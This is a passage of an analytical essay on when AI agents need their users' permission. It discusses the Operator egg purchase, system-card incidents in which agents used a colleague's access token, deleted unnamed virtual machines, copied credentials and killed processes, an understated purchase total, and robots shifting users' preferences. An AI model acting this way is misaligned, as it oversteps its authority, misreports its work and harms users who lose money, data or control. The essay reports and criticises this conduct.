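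The content of the wish is also a problem. When Japa Pallikkathayil's colleague wants you to ask before you borrow his book, he wants his answer to settle whether you may. A robot that asked him and then weighed his answer along with other evidence would not satisfy that wish. It would have to treat his no as final, so an accurate model of his wants would already have to contain the idea of permission. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that attempts to repair preference models by adding preferences about preferences rely on judgments from outside the model about what matters.

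The reply is still useful to designers, because no robot can ask about everything, and a good model of what people mind would help it ask about the letters rather than a dead light bulb.

### What the constraint costs

Requiring a robot to get permission will sometimes leave the person it serves worse off. When the robot is 99% sure of what she wants, asking about the boxes gives her 9.4 on average, while acting without asking would give her 9.7. The loss is small, but it recurs with every request. If the robot cannot reach her, it must leave the boxes alone, and she loses the whole 9.7. If it smells smoke in the garage, it should not wait for her to answer the phone, so the constraint needs an exception for emergencies like the one Justice Brown allowed surgeons.

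Frequent requests also make people's answers worse. Someone who has to approve forty small actions a day will soon approve them without reading, and may approve the request about the letters the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that fatigue and lack of time affect how closely they monitor an AI agent. It recommends keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for, and making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions.

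Standing permission reduces the number of requests. If the woman has a hundred boxes, asking about each of them reduces the payoff by 50, but she can say once that anything on the left-hand shelf may go. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies whether people without a software background can write rules like this for an agent in plain language. A rule is less precise than a decision about each box, so she must be able to change it later. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found few that let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given.

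Withdrawing permission may not be enough if the robot has passed it on to another agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that one agent may keep acting on consent that the user has already withdrawn from another. It also asks whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who have never dealt with the agent. If some of the letters are from the woman's sister, the sister's permission may matter too.

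### Consent, boundaries and roles

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, complains that AI researchers had used consent without giving machines a way to represent or reason about it. In his example, an agent that wants to post a picture of its user with her friends has her consent but also needs theirs. For consent to be valid, Singh says, the person must, among other things, communicate it, be free from coercion, understand and pay attention to what she is agreeing to, and not be misled by the other party or under his power. He considers the usual practice in computing, where people are shown a notice and click to accept, a poor substitute because few users can work out what will happen to their information.

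These conditions would rule out pestering the owner of the boxes or hiding what the dump does. But two of Singh's requirements are too strong. He requires the person's beliefs to be complete as well as true, but patients give valid consent to operations even though nobody knows everything about them. He also says that, ideally, anyone whom an action might adversely affect must consent to it. An agent that buys its user the last ticket to a concert disappoints somebody else, but it doesn't need that person's consent, because the ticket wasn't theirs. A machine therefore has to know which acts require consent before it can look for it.

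Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that utility theory lacks the idea of a boundary, meaning something that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as skin, a fence around a yard or a national border. In one of his examples, Alex would like to hug his boss in a culture where people do not touch each other without consent. The boss's personal space is a boundary, and asking permission is the accepted way to cross it.

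Critch supports this with a point about zero in utility theory. The standard axioms describe how a person ranks outcomes and how strongly she prefers them, but they do not identify any outcome as her zero. Theories of bargaining need a zero, usually what each side gets if talks break down. Critch observes that this fallback means little unless something protects it. A buyer who dislikes the price can go home. A robber's victim also chooses the better of two options when he hands over his wallet, but the robber has taken away the option of walking off with it. In the off-switch game, 0 is the value of the robot switching off. Critch's idea would explain why that is the right zero, since it is what the woman has if nobody crosses her boundary.

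In a comment on the post, Jan Kulveit objected that biologists and others had long understood the importance of boundaries to living systems. Critch replied that he was talking about fields built on utility, such as economics and game theory. A more serious problem is that physical boundaries do not match the things people have a right to decide about. Bacteria have membranes, but we don't need their consent to take antibiotics. A bicycle left in the street has no boundary around it but still belongs to someone. Boundaries of skin and home are a good first guess about where a machine should ask permission, but property and privacy also depend on social rules.

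*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow such rules. It criticises the common assumption that a system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible. It accepts learning preferences for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people can readily trade quality against cost. But people often have no settled preference between things they value in different ways. The woman may be unable to say whether an empty garage matters more than her letters, and then the robot has no U to estimate. A permission rule can handle this, because the robot leaves the boxes where they are until she decides.

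Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good human assistant asks before throwing things away, so a machine held to the same standard would have a reason to ask however sure it was. The standard would determine when the assistant must ask, but only the owner could answer. Edelman and colleagues continue this work with "thick models of value", meant to distinguish people's values from addictions, passing fads and social pressure. They concede that these models are still mostly theoretical.

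### Machines that change what people want

All of this assumes that the person's wants stay the same while the machine learns them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game so that the person's reward function is fixed from the start. But people change, partly because of the systems that serve them. Neth notes that a robot's proposal may alter what its user prefers, and that the robot might then have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. He cites Russell's worry that social media algorithms designed to increase engagement have such an incentive.

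The garage example shows why this is tempting. If the probability that the woman wants the garage cleared is 0.9, waiting for her decision is worth 9, because one time in ten she wants to keep the letters and nothing happens. If the robot could first talk her out of her attachment to them, clearing the garage would always be worth 10 to her. It could then ask her, she would honestly say yes, and she would be pleased with the result. Neth points out that this problem would remain even if machines always let people switch them off.

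A designer might tell the robot to go by the wants she has now. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, this also risks shifting people's preferences in undesirable ways. A robot might interfere even if it never gave her a new desire. If she likes smoking today, a robot that served only today's wants would have a reason to keep her away from the friend who might persuade her to quit. Avoiding bad influence requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing someone, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to do this. Rosemary Carter's exception for "warped" preferences and Chwang's reply about brainwashing raised the same difficulty for doctors and parents.

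The permission constraint helps a little, because the robot still has to ask and cannot enlarge its permissions just by changing what she wants. But the change makes her more likely to agree, so the constraint protects her only if deliberate attempts to change her wants also need permission. She might well give that permission, since people ask friends to help them enjoy running or lose interest in gambling, and a robot could help in the same way if asked.

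Such permission is least reliable when the influence lasts a long time. Suppose she lets the robot encourage her to be less sentimental, and a month later it asks whether it may encourage her more strongly. Her second yes comes partly from the first month's encouragement, and a third would come partly from the encouragement that followed the second. She would do better to set a limit and an end date before the robot starts, and to allow changes to either only if a friend who has not had the same encouragement agrees.

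## A dozen eggs bought by an AI agent

Companies now sell AI agents that can spend their users' money and delete their files. In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked one to look for cheap eggs, and it bought some.

### What happened

The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser for its user. Fowler describes the episode in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. To search, it needed his logins for grocery delivery services. He did not think at the time about the credit cards he had saved with those services.

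Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler told it he was fine with adding more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery was $7.99, service fees were $4 and the bag was 25 cents. It had also added a $3 tip and $3 for priority delivery, which brought the total to $31.43. It reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

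According to OpenAI, Operator should ask the user to confirm any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but it did not ask Fowler. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that this had happened to other users too. The company had also begun tightening the confirmation requirements and improving the detection of unclear cases in which the agent should ask.

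### Bad shopping and unauthorised shopping

Operator misjudged what Fowler wanted. He had asked for the cheapest eggs, and it paid more than twice the price it had already seen, plus $3 to get them sooner. It also bought the eggs when he had only asked it to find them.

Better shopping would have corrected only the first of these faults. Suppose Operator had found a dozen organic eggs for $2 with free delivery, the best deal in the city, and Fowler had run out of eggs and was delighted when they arrived. Operator would still have spent his money without his permission, because asking what something costs is not agreeing to buy it.

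Fowler had also asked Operator to look for a less expensive plan from his internet provider. It reported one for $13 a month, but it had missed a minus sign, and the plan was $13 a month cheaper than the $68 he was paying. When he asked for the full price, Operator also found that the price would go up by $16 after an introductory period, which made the plan a bad deal. People often ask someone to find a thing because they have not yet decided whether to get it, and if Operator had signed Fowler up straight away, he would have had a plan that he rejected as soon as he understood it.

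If Fowler had said "buy me the cheapest dozen you can find" and Operator had searched properly but missed one cheaper shop, it would have had permission to buy, and its only fault would have been failing to find the cheapest eggs.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* automatically classifies the purchase under "lack of capability or robustness". The label fits the high price better than the lack of permission. A more capable agent would probably find cheaper eggs, but it would also be better at completing purchases nobody asked for.

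### What a request authorises

A request gives permission for some of the steps that would help fulfil it, but not all. The table compares Fowler's request with an imaginary one from a woman who asks an agent to tidy her files.

| | "Find the cheapest dozen eggs I can have delivered" | "Tidy my downloads folder" |
|---|---|---|
| **The end** | Knowing where the cheapest eggs are | A folder in which she can find things |
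| **Steps the person names** | Adding eggs to the basket to check the price, which Fowler allowed later | None |
| **Steps the request plainly requires** | Searching shops, logging in, entering the address | Reading file names, making subfolders, moving files into them |
| **Steps that would merely help** | Buying the eggs | Deleting old installers and duplicate photos |

When a person asks an agent to tidy a folder, they authorise the steps they name and the steps the request plainly requires. The goal by itself doesn't authorise any step, since deleting every file would also make the folder tidy. The agent can use the goal to choose among the steps it may take, such as whether to sort the files by date or by project.

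A person who permits a specific step usually permits it for a purpose. Fowler said that Operator could add eggs to the basket to check the final price. Operator therefore had permission to put four dozen in the basket, note the total and empty the basket again, but not to pay.

A request plainly requires a step if the task cannot be done without it and the person could have known this when asking. Suppose a grocery site showed its delivery fee only after payment. Operator would have had to buy the eggs to learn the full price there, but Fowler could not have known that. In that case, Operator should have told him that it could not find out the price without placing an order.

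Many helpful steps need no permission. Operator could have put the prices in a table without being asked, because this would not have used anything of Fowler's. It needed his permission to spend his money, just as it would need it to delete his files or write to people in his name. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly distinguishes an action the user authorised from one that is merely related to the user's goal.

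The same words can authorise more in one setting than in another. A hotel guest who asks the doorman to find her a taxi wants him to get her one, not just tell her where taxis are. But Fowler was still comparing prices. He asked for the cheapest eggs he *could* have delivered, and when he let Operator add more eggs, he said it was to check the price.

"Tidy" is more ambiguous. Someone who tidies a kitchen throws away the banana skins, and some people would expect an agent to delete ten copies of the same form. Others would be upset to lose a photo that looked like a duplicate but was the only unedited version. Instead of guessing which kind of person it is working for, the agent can move the apparent duplicates into a separate folder and ask once, at the end, whether to delete them.

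### Access and permission

Giving someone access for one purpose does not permit every use of it. If you give a neighbour your key so that he can feed the cat, he may not also borrow your coat. Fowler logged in so that Operator could search for eggs, so even if OpenAI had argued that he gave it access to his card, that would not show that he consented to the purchase.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a harder case. The technology investor Matt Shumer said that a coding agent had removed almost all the files on his Mac, and posted a screenshot of the command. He acknowledged that he had used a full-access mode, in which the agent runs directly on his computer. Shumer accepted a risk by choosing this mode, and he could hardly complain that the agent did not ask about each command. But the mode only gave the agent more freedom in how it did his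 task, and deleting his other files was not part of that task.

### What developers report about later models

Developers have described the same problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the model was at times "overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking the user's permission.

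In one case, an Anthropic employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model was not logged in. Without asking the employee to log in, it searched an internal system, found an access token (a string that works like a password) and used it, even though it had information that the token belonged to someone else. In another case, it thought a process it had started was broken, so it shut down every process the user was running on that system.

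The employee who wanted the code change could have let the model use his own account, but he could not have permitted it to use a colleague's. Even if the model had identified exactly what he wanted, it would have needed somebody else's agreement to use the colleague's account.

Anthropic collected these individual incidents from staff who tried the model before its release, so they do not show how often such things happen. Anthropic judged the model about as trustworthy as its predecessor overall, better at following instructions by some measures, and less likely to take directly destructive actions. Anthropic could reduce the model's excess initiative in coding by changing its instructions, but this did not work when the model operated a computer through the screen, as Operator does.

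OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares the GPT-5.6 Sol model with GPT-5.5. Each model continued the opening parts of internal OpenAI coding sessions in a simulation, and an automated monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI says the rates were low for both. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible, and warns that internal use differs from external use.

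One user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking, shut down active processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. The user presumably wanted to clear out machines he no longer needed, but his permission covered only the three he named, just as Anna Mohr's covered only her right ear.

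Another user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine. This may have been the only way to keep the job going. But the user had no reason to expect it when he made the request, so Sol should have told him why the job had stopped.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model treating actions as allowed unless somebody has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited them. For anything that belongs to the user, the model should instead treat actions as prohibited unless the user has allowed them. Fowler did not tell Operator not to buy eggs, and he did not need to, because the money was his.

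OpenAI defines level 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. This is a sensible way to pick out the worst cases, but it depends on what users would mind, so it would miss unauthorised acts that turn out well. Buying the $2 organic eggs would not reach level 3, because few people would strongly object to it.

### Treating open preferences as settled

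Agents will keep misjudging what people want if they cannot tell when a person's preferences leave a question open. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four language models on this ability: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B. The 3,360 prompts included questions that the given preferences answered and similar questions that they left open.

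Some of the questions concerned bundles. Suppose a woman ranks four dishes in the order soup, salad, pasta, curry, and the question is whether she would rather have soup and curry together or salad and pasta. The correct response is that nobody can tell without asking her, because one pair contains both her favourite and her least favourite.

In the main tests of such bundles, each model said it could not decide in at most 20% of its answers, and GPT-OSS 120B never said so. At least 80% of the time, the models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, which in this example would be the soup and curry bundle. They did this even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. They were nearly always right when one bundle was clearly better, so they had understood the task.

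Hosseini and colleagues considered whether their scoring was too strict, since a model might reasonably pick a bundle and state its assumptions. Giving credit for such answers raised no model's score by more than 17 percentage points. They also replaced the abstract items with real dishes and described a person choosing a meal. GPT-5.2 still failed to recognise an open question in any of its 60 answers.

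The models did better on some other questions. For example, GPT-5.2 often recognised that a question about an item missing from a person's ranking had no answer. The researchers also gave the models lists of statements that a person preferred one item to another, then asked about two items that no chain of statements connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised this in 13% of its answers for the shortest lists and in none for the longest. When the options included "not enough information to decide", all four models recognised this every time.

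With that option, Claude's accuracy on answerable questions about the longest lists fell from 100% to 33%, while Gemini's stayed at 100%. A developer who encourages an agent to admit uncertainty may therefore get one that also asks about things its user has already made clear. All four models are older than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models may do better.

Fowler's request left a question of this kind open. Four dozen eggs from Mercato would have cost $23.96 before fees, enough to meet the minimum order, whereas one dozen from Instacart cost $31.43 with fees. Whether he would have preferred 48 eggs depends on how many he could eat, and an agent that recognised this would have asked him. But the study tests only whether models notice that a preference is unsettled, so an agent with a perfect score could still have bought a single dozen without permission once it was sure he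 wanted one.

### The gap between authorising and executing

*The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with permission more directly. The gap is the difference between what a person intends to authorise and what an agent does. The paper distinguishes the task the person wants done from the limits she sets on how the agent may do it, and it leaves out cases in which an agent stays within those limits but does the job badly.

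In their example, a traveller asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston the next morning for under $250. One agent picks an 8:00 flight, a second finds an economy ticket for $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, so she pays $263. Each part of the system did its job acceptably, but none compared the final charge with her limit.

Wu and colleagues trace such failures to three sources. A person's instructions may leave things out, such as whether her spending limit includes taxes. An agent may treat something it reads, such as an airline's banner recommending business class, as though it came from her. Her limits may also get lost when one agent hands work to another. Wu and colleagues want developers to check for all three while the agent is working, because a check on the original instructions would come too early to catch the last two.

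The paper argues for a way of diagnosing failures and does not report an experiment. It responds to the possible complaint that it only relabels known problems by arguing that the same failure can have different causes, which need different remedies. That seems right for the traveller, since a clearer instruction would not have helped if the booking service never received it.

It is less helpful for the eggs. Fowler's request was complete even though he never mentioned buying, because people who ask for a price don't also list what the other person must not do after finding it out.

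Defining the gap by what a person *intends* to authorise also raises a difficulty. Suppose the traveller types $520 when she means $250, and the agent books a flight for $400. She did not intend to authorise this, so by that definition there is a gap. On a behavioural view of consent, though, she gave permission, because the agent did what she told it. Someone who thinks consent is a state of mind would say she did not give permission, but would not blame the agent's developer. A developer can check an agent's conduct against what the user said and could reasonably have meant, but not against a slip that nobody could have noticed.

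### An agent that asks about everything

An agent that asked Fowler before opening each web page would be of little use to him. He complained in The Washington Post that one of Operator's biggest limitations was that it constantly paused to ask for information. OpenAI now also treats needless questions as a fault, and has a test for agents that avoid work by asking for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires it.

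This is a good reason to limit questions, but a poor excuse for buying the eggs without asking. Operator could have searched every shop in the city without interrupting Fowler, then asked him one question before paying, of the kind OpenAI's own policy required. Answering would have taken him a few seconds and saved him $31.43.

Asking would have helped only if Operator had described the purchase correctly. Suppose it had asked to buy the eggs for $19.68, the total it later reported, and Fowler had said yes. He would have agreed to pay $19.68, not $31.43. An agent that misreads a checkout page can therefore go beyond its user's permission even when it asks first. A safer agent would recheck the total before paying and ask the user again if it had changed.

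Fowler could also have given Operator standing permission to buy the eggs if the total, including all fees, came to less than $10. It would then have been allowed to buy eggs within that limit while he was away from his desk, but not the ones it found on Instacart. OpenAI says that developers who build on GPT-5.6 can also set their own policy on when it must ask for confirmation. This is useful for a shop whose customers order the same groceries every week. But if a developer turns off confirmation for payments, each customer must still have agreed to let the agent spend her money.

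## Predicting which personal data a user would agree to share

Fowler gave Operator his address so it could look for eggs. An agent that books a holiday needs much more, such as a passport number, date of birth and calendar, and must pass some of this to airlines and hotels. IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018) describes using personal information without consent as an invasion of privacy.

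In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that a "permission assistant" should make many of these decisions for the user. It would learn from her earlier answers to predict her answer to each new request. They built a trial version and tested how often its predictions were right.

### What people said they would share

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a paid research platform, and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. Each of 20 questions described a request, such as retrieving last year's tax filing, and the data the assistant would give a tool to carry it out. For each item, participants could tell the assistant to always share it, share it this time but ask again, withhold it this time but ask again, or never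 share it. Five questions also included data that the task did not need, and the researchers warned participants to watch for this.

People chose "always share" most often for entertainment (55.6% of the time) and least often for finance (22.2%). Almost all of them (97%) shared at least one item the task did not need, and when they mistakenly thought an item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. They did notice some of the assistant's mistakes, and trusted it less afterwards. The share of people who never chose "always share" was 17.2% when the assistant asked only for necessary data and 25.6% when it also asked for unnecessary data.

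### How the predictor works

The predictor combines two methods. The first uses OpenAI's language model o3-mini. The researchers gave it a list of the user's past decisions and a plain-English description of her, including her age range, education and attitude to privacy. The model then predicted her answer to a new request and gave a confidence level for the prediction.

The second method is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products that similar customers have bought. If two people have made the same choices about sharing their calendars and fitness data, one person's choice about her home address is evidence about the other's. Collaborative filtering can't predict choices about a type of data that nobody has been asked about, but the language model can. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the language model the more reliable predictions from collaborative filtering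 as extra examples.

The researchers trained the system on four fifths of the questions each person had answered and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every question. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language model alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone, so combining them helped only slightly. Users had approved 92.8% of the requests that the system approved (its precision).

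With no record of a user's earlier decisions, the system's accuracy was 66.9%. A program that approved everything would have been right more often, because 69.3% of the answers in the test were approvals. The system's precision was 83%, so its predictions did carry some information about these users, but it had little basis for deciding on behalf of a new user. Adding the user's decisions on one to four questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

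### What the figures leave out

Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy when the system decides only the 25.9% of requests in which it is confident. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 wrong, and leave the other 741 to the user. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers trained and tested the system only on "always share" and "never share" answers, 7,563 of them from 181 people. On average, participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7%. The remaining 55.5% of the time, they told the assistant to ask them again.

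It was reasonable to leave these answers out of a first test, because the researchers wanted to learn which decisions people were happy to hand over. But a real assistant would not be able to tell in advance which decisions those were. Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" has given permission for this request and withheld it for future ones. A system that learns to predict only yes or no may correctly predict "yes" and then fail to ask her next time. A system that respected every "ask me next time" and decided only when confident would spare her roughly one prompt in nine.

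### A thousand approved requests

If the system approves 1,000 requests with a precision of 92.8%, about 72 of them are requests the user would have refused. These are clear refusals by the study's definition, because the person had answered "never share" in each case.

These mistakes would affect some users more than others. The system never wrongly approved a request for 37.2% of users. For the fifth of users whose answers it predicted worst, its precision averaged 69.2%, so 308 of every 1,000 approvals would be wrong.

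The system is likely to work badly for private people, even if its error rates are the same for them as for other users. Overall, it approved 85.2% of the requests that users would have allowed and 15.2% of those they would have refused. If those rates held for a man who would refuse 800 of 1,000 requests, the system would approve about 170 of the 200 he would allow and about 122 of the 800 he would refuse. More than two fifths of the requests it approved would be ones he would have refused.

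However, the system tended to err by refusing when the data was most sensitive. It correctly predicted every answer about hobbies and fitness goals but only 59.1% of answers about payment details, where it refused most of the requests that people would have allowed. A wrong refusal can leave a flight unbooked, but the user can correct it when she finds out, whereas she can't take back a bank account number once a company has it.

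### Whether a correct prediction gives permission

The other 928 approvals match what the user would have said. Whether the assistant had permission to give them depends on how it came to be the one deciding.

| | The 928 she would have allowed | The 72 she would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody asked her about the assistant** | No permission | No permission |
| **She switched it on, and the request falls within her limits** | Permission | Usually permission, though sharing was a mistake |
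| **The company enrolled her by default** | No permission, unless she knew and chose to leave it on | The same |

Suppose Leila asks her agent to book a restaurant table for Friday. Her request covers giving the restaurant her name and the time, because it could not hold a table without them. The booking service also asks for her date of birth, to send her a birthday offer. The permission assistant correctly predicts that she would agree to share it.

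If nobody has asked Leila whether an assistant may decide which of her personal data to share, it shares her date of birth without permission, just as the neighbour took the bicycle without permission. Doctors who use a patient preference predictor have an excuse, because the patient is unconscious and can't be asked, but the assistant could ask Leila on her phone.

She may not care about this one date, but if she doesn't know that the assistant is guessing, she can't find the requests it gets wrong. The assistant can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one when it shares her data, so it can't justify the 928 correct guesses by pointing out that they are not among the 72 wrong ones.

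Now suppose Leila switched the assistant on herself. She told it that when she asks for a booking, it may give the restaurant or hotel her contact details, birthday and diet, using its judgment about what she would accept, and that it must ask her before sharing anything else. The assistant may then share her birthday because of her instructions. Its prediction of what she would accept only helps it use the discretion she gave it.

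So some of the 72 are permitted too. If the assistant tells a hotel that Leila is vegetarian and she would rather it hadn't, it has made a mistake but stayed within her permission, like a friend who is allowed to borrow any of her books and takes the novel she was about to finish.

If the user told the assistant "share only what I would agree to", every wrong guess goes beyond her permission, but if she told it "use your judgment", a reasonable wrong guess does not. A developer who offers the first instruction is promising something the assistant can't deliver, since it will sometimes guess wrong. The developer should offer the second and tell users roughly how often the assistant makes mistakes, because someone who believes it never shares anything she would refuse has not understood what she is agreeing to.

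### Enrolling people by default

Companies often enrol people in a service and let them opt out. Under that approach, Leila's assistant would have been running since she installed the agent, and the setting to turn it off would be somewhere in a menu.

Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, reports surveys about a similar idea that he calls "predictive shopping". A seller uses data on a customer's past purchases to predict what the customer will want next, then sends it and charges for it without waiting for an order. Most of the people surveyed preferred to choose for themselves.

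Some people would gladly sign up for predictive shopping, and there is no reason in the surveys to stop them. But they can still object if nobody asks them first, just as a colleague who would gladly lend his book can object if someone takes it without asking.

Enrolment figures are a poor guide to how many people have agreed. In two German communities that enrol residents in green energy programmes automatically, well over 90% take part. In other German towns, where residents have to sign up, about 1% do. Opinions about energy can't differ that much between towns, so most residents in both kinds of town are probably just keeping the default. Many may be pleased with their green electricity, but a company can't conclude that they agreed to it just because they haven't opted out.

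Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied enrolment in 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that American employers offer. When a company required new employees to say whether they wanted to join, the share who joined at the start was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. Many of those who would otherwise have done nothing were therefore not refusing to join, and by the same reasoning, many people who do nothing when a company enrols them automatically are not agreeing to it.

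Doing nothing can be a way of agreeing. If the chair of a meeting proposes to finish at four unless anyone objects, silence counts as agreement when everyone has heard the proposal, can easily object, and knows how she will take their silence. Most default settings fall far short of these conditions, but one could meet them if the agent told Leila plainly what it was about to do and gave her an obvious way to decline.

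Many people think automatic pension enrolment is a good policy even though employees have not agreed to it. Defending the default in the same way means arguing that people can be enrolled without their permission because it is good for them, and that argument is stronger for pensions. An employee can stop her contributions and keep her savings, whereas Leila can't recover her data by opting out. A company can also easily make each new user choose whether to turn the assistant on.

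Sunstein warns that forcing people to choose can itself be paternalistic, because many would rather leave some decisions to someone they trust. He thinks the right approach depends largely on how burdensome it is to decide and how harmful mistakes would be. This is a good argument for offering Leila an assistant, since she may be busy and find these questions tedious, but not for switching it on without asking her. Asking her once whether she wants to delegate these decisions takes a few seconds, and if she says yes, she no longer has to make them herself.

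### What a click shows

Wu and colleagues turn to prediction because they think the usual ways of asking for permission will not work for agents. A phone app can ask for camera access at installation because its developers know it will need the camera. An agent often can't list the data it will need until it has started a task. It could ask about each item as it goes, but one request may involve so many items that a person who had to approve them all might as well do the task herself. They cite research on voice assistants that found people want control but dislike constant prompts.

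People also stop reading what they are approving. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, cite a study suggesting that only 0.2% of people buying software open the licence agreement for at least one second, and an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters online would take about 40 minutes a day. Some firms also hide the option to refuse. A person who clicks "accept" for the thirtieth time that day may only want to make the box go away. If consent is a state of mind, she may not have consented at all, and even if her click counts as agreement, she hardly knows what she has agreed to.

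This is a strong objection to asking about everything. But it gives only limited support to prediction, because the predictor learns from people's clicks. If those clicks show little real agreement, an accurate prediction shows only that she would have clicked, not that she would have agreed after thinking about it. The participants in the study may have been tired too. Those in the final data made an average of about 42 "always" or "never" choices each, besides their other answers, in a session of around 18 minutes. They also often shared data that the task did not need, and a system that learns from their choices will learn to repeat those mistakes.

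*Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (Frischmann and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes the opposite remedy. It argues that the law should require evidence that people understood what they agreed to, and that the way to get this evidence is to slow people down. Companies already do this in online training courses, where employees must answer questions about the material before continuing. A quiz before every restaurant booking would be too much, but Leila might accept one when she switches on an assistant that will make hundreds of decisions for her. It could ask her what she thinks will happen when a hotel requests her passport number, and correct her if she is wrong.

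### Standing permission for an assistant

A standing permission with clear limits solves most of the problem of constant prompts. Leila decides once, while she is paying attention, and the assistant then asks only about requests outside her limits. Friends develop such permissions over years of lending each other things, but an assistant that may deal with hundreds of companies needs explicit limits from the start. These should specify which data can be shared, with whom and for what purpose. The study supports this, because people's answers varied even within a single area of life. For travel, participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving stored documents, mostly things like passport scans.

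The predictor must not be able to widen the limits. Learning from a hundred restaurant bookings that Leila says yes to nearly everything does not authorise it to start sharing her medical records. Keeping the limits separate also improves security. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* quotes Brian Sathianathan, the chief technology officer of a software company, who warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a PDF that gradually change which data the system treats as necessary. A fixed rule that the system must always ask before sharing passport numbers would still hold after the predictor had been manipulated.

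If the assistant tells Leila afterwards what it has shared, she can correct it before it repeats a mistake. This cannot undo the sharing, so the assistant should ask first about any data she could not bear to have shared wrongly. Notices can also become as tiresome as prompts. Leila will not read a weekly list of 200 items, but she might read a message saying that the assistant gave her phone number to a company for the first time.

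A user must also be able to withdraw permission without having to remember every permission she has given. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* points out that most consent tools expect a person to tick a box once, then assume her consent lasts until she says otherwise. This suits an assistant poorly, because its user may change jobs, fall ill or leave her husband. Suppose Leila allowed her assistant to share her calendar with her husband, and they have since separated. From its records, the assistant would predict that she is happy for him to see where she will be on Friday. An expiry date would force it to ask again, and a good assistant would also ask when it learned that her circumstances had changed. Wu and colleagues accept that people's preferences change and that a full system would need ways to revoke permission, which they leave to later work.

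Limits and notices will not help much if the assistant serves someone else's interests. Pasquale and Carter expect people to use AI agents to reject objectionable privacy terms, and fear that companies which profit from data will supply lenient agents and promote them in their app stores. A lenient assistant could comply with everything Leila had said and still decide every doubtful case in favour of sharing. She would have let it use its judgment on the understanding that it was judging what *she* would accept. If the company had adjusted the system to approve more requests without telling her, it would have misled her about what she was switching on, and she could fairly say that she had never agreed to that.

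Even with an honest assistant, there is a problem Leila can't solve by setting her own limits carefully. Pasquale and Carter give the example of a bank that offers customers a small discount if they let its app track what they do in other apps. Each customer may understand the offer and freely accept it. But once enough customers accept, the bank knows a great deal about how its customers live, and may earn far more from this than the discounts cost it. Pasquale and Carter suggest that customers should perhaps receive a share of what their data is worth, and that people should not be able to sign away some kinds of control over it. A regulator could agree that every customer gave the bank permission and still forbid the bank to ask for it.
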